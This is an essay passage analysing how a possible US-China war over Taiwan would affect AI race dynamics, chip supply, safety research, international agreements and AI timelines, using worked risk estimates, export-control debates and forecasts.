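Whether a war raises or lowers total risk depends on how much the delay helps researchers and how likely the war makes a tight race. As in the earlier worked example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 24% in a tight race and 8% in a relaxed one, and the two are equally likely without a war, so total risk is 16%. If the delay helps researchers cut both risks by a quarter, a war lowers total risk unless it pushes the chance of a tight race above 83%. If the delay cuts both risks by only a tenth, the threshold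 falls to 61%. These numbers are invented, but a war between the United States and China could easily make a tight race that likely, and the extra time would have to be very useful to offset the added risk.

The balance differs between the three kinds of conflict.

| | Delay to AI | American lead | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | One to two years, if the war destroys the fabs | Holds at first, then depends on new fabs | Extreme if America fights |
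| Blockade | Months | Changes little if it is short | High |
| Settlement | Little or none | Shrinks if China gets chips or tools | Might fall |

A blockade looks like the worst trade-off for AI risk, because it would create much of the hostility of a war but delay AI by only a few months. If TSMC kept making chips from stockpiled materials, the unsold chips could quickly reach developers when the blockade ended. The delay argument is strongest for an invasion in which the fabs are lost but America stays out, because AI would slow down without a war between the two leading AI powers. A settlement might reduce hostility, but if it gave China better chips, it would also shorten the lead that Amodei and others want to use for safety work.

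### Whether export controls make an attack more likely

Analysts often say Taiwan's chip industry protects it as a "silicon shield", because a war would cut China off from chips it needs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American export controls weaken this protection, because once China cannot buy the best chips from Taiwan, it has less to lose if the fabs stop, while American AI still depends on them. If Chinese leaders came to fear that America was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, they could see attacking Taiwan as a way to slow America down. They would also have a reason to act early, since an attack would slow America less as Arizona's chip output grew.

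The Council on Foreign Relations says China's interest in Taiwan has little to do with chips. Beijing wanted unification long before large language models existed. Chinese regulators are also considering banning Chinese chip designers from using foreign fabs, including TSMC's, which would be odd if China planned to seize those fabs for its own use. This is a good reason to doubt that China would invade to capture the fabs, but it doesn't address Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's worry that China would attack to deny them to America. China would lose less from such an attack if it had already stopped using TSMC.

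Still, the deterrent effect of Taiwan's chip industry seems mostly intact. The export controls cover only the most advanced chips, and China's factories need many others, as well as open sea lanes. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost China 11% of its GDP in the first year and the United States 6.6%. The controls on chipmaking tools also make the fabs less valuable to capture, because ASML would be unlikely to maintain its machines under Chinese occupation. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises the possibility that this dependence on Dutch machines could itself deter a war.

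American officials told Reuters that they expected restraint before 2028 and more danger afterwards. Their reasons were all about elections and the state of China's armed forces, and they did not mention chips either. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves say that politics will remain the main consideration. The controls therefore probably add a little to the incentive to attack, and would add much more if Beijing became convinced that superintelligence was close and America would reach it first. Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 suggests that it did not yet believe this.

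### Safety research and agreements in wartime

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers what would happen if leaders realised mid-war how important AI is. It predicts secret government projects, attacks on fabs and data centres, and little room for safety research or coordination. It adds that the two sides might sabotage each other enough to delay powerful AI considerably.

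Some safety work would continue under secrecy, because armies also want systems that do what they are told. But outside evaluators would probably lose their access to companies, and teams might never learn about flaws that others had found. Agreements would suffer more than safety work, because neither government would let the other's inspectors into its data centres. A malfunctioning AI system is also much easier to mistake for an attack when real attacks are happening, so the governments would most need their new channel for AI incidents when it was hardest to trust.

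In Armstrong and colleagues' model, secrecy makes the race safer, but not by enough to offset the added hostility of a war. When two teams can see each other's capabilities and their enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 23%. If a war hid each team's capability from the other but raised enmity to 1, the chance would be 33%.

If war cut off most new chips, a government with emergency powers could more easily count the existing ones and decide who used them, which is one part of compute governance. It would probably give them to its own military projects, but the experience of rationing compute would make it easier to enforce a limit on AI training after the war.

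### What an outbreak would reveal

A war over Taiwan would change AI risk mostly through its effects, and its outbreak alone might reveal very little about AI. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, expects Xi Jinping not to attack in the coming years unless Taiwan declares independence or crosses another of Beijing's red lines. It also points out that Mao went to war in 1950 and 1962, when China was badly unprepared, because he believed he had no choice. If China attacked after a declaration of independence, observers should hardly change their view of how either government would behave in an AI race, because the attack would have been about equally likely whatever the two governments thought of AI.

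She would learn more from an attack that had no political trigger and came soon after an American breakthrough in AI. It would suggest that Beijing believed AI could give the United States a decisive lead, and would accept enormous losses to prevent that. If the two sides spared each other's data centres, or let some chips through a blockade, that would also be evidence that they could keep to limits on AI even while fighting.

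### If powerful AI arrives first

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* was written when some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had moved their median dates for superintelligence into the 2030s. By those forecasts, a war over Taiwan might well come before superintelligence. The AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, when an invasion is unlikely, judging by the markets. Even a war that began in January 2028 would barely affect finished models before the end of that year, because developers would still be using chips they already had.

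If powerful AI arrives first, a later war could still matter. Each country would have roughly the chips it owned when the fighting started, and those chips would limit how many AI systems it could run as researchers. The shortage could delay superhuman AI, but governments at war would be unlikely to use the extra time to be careful. AI would also be a more likely cause of the war, because the fear that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe would then be based on a real breakthrough.

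Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2027 can almost ignore Taiwan when estimating the date, but someone who expects it in 2032 should account for the chance that an invasion begins before 2030, which is roughly one in three on the prediction market Manifold.
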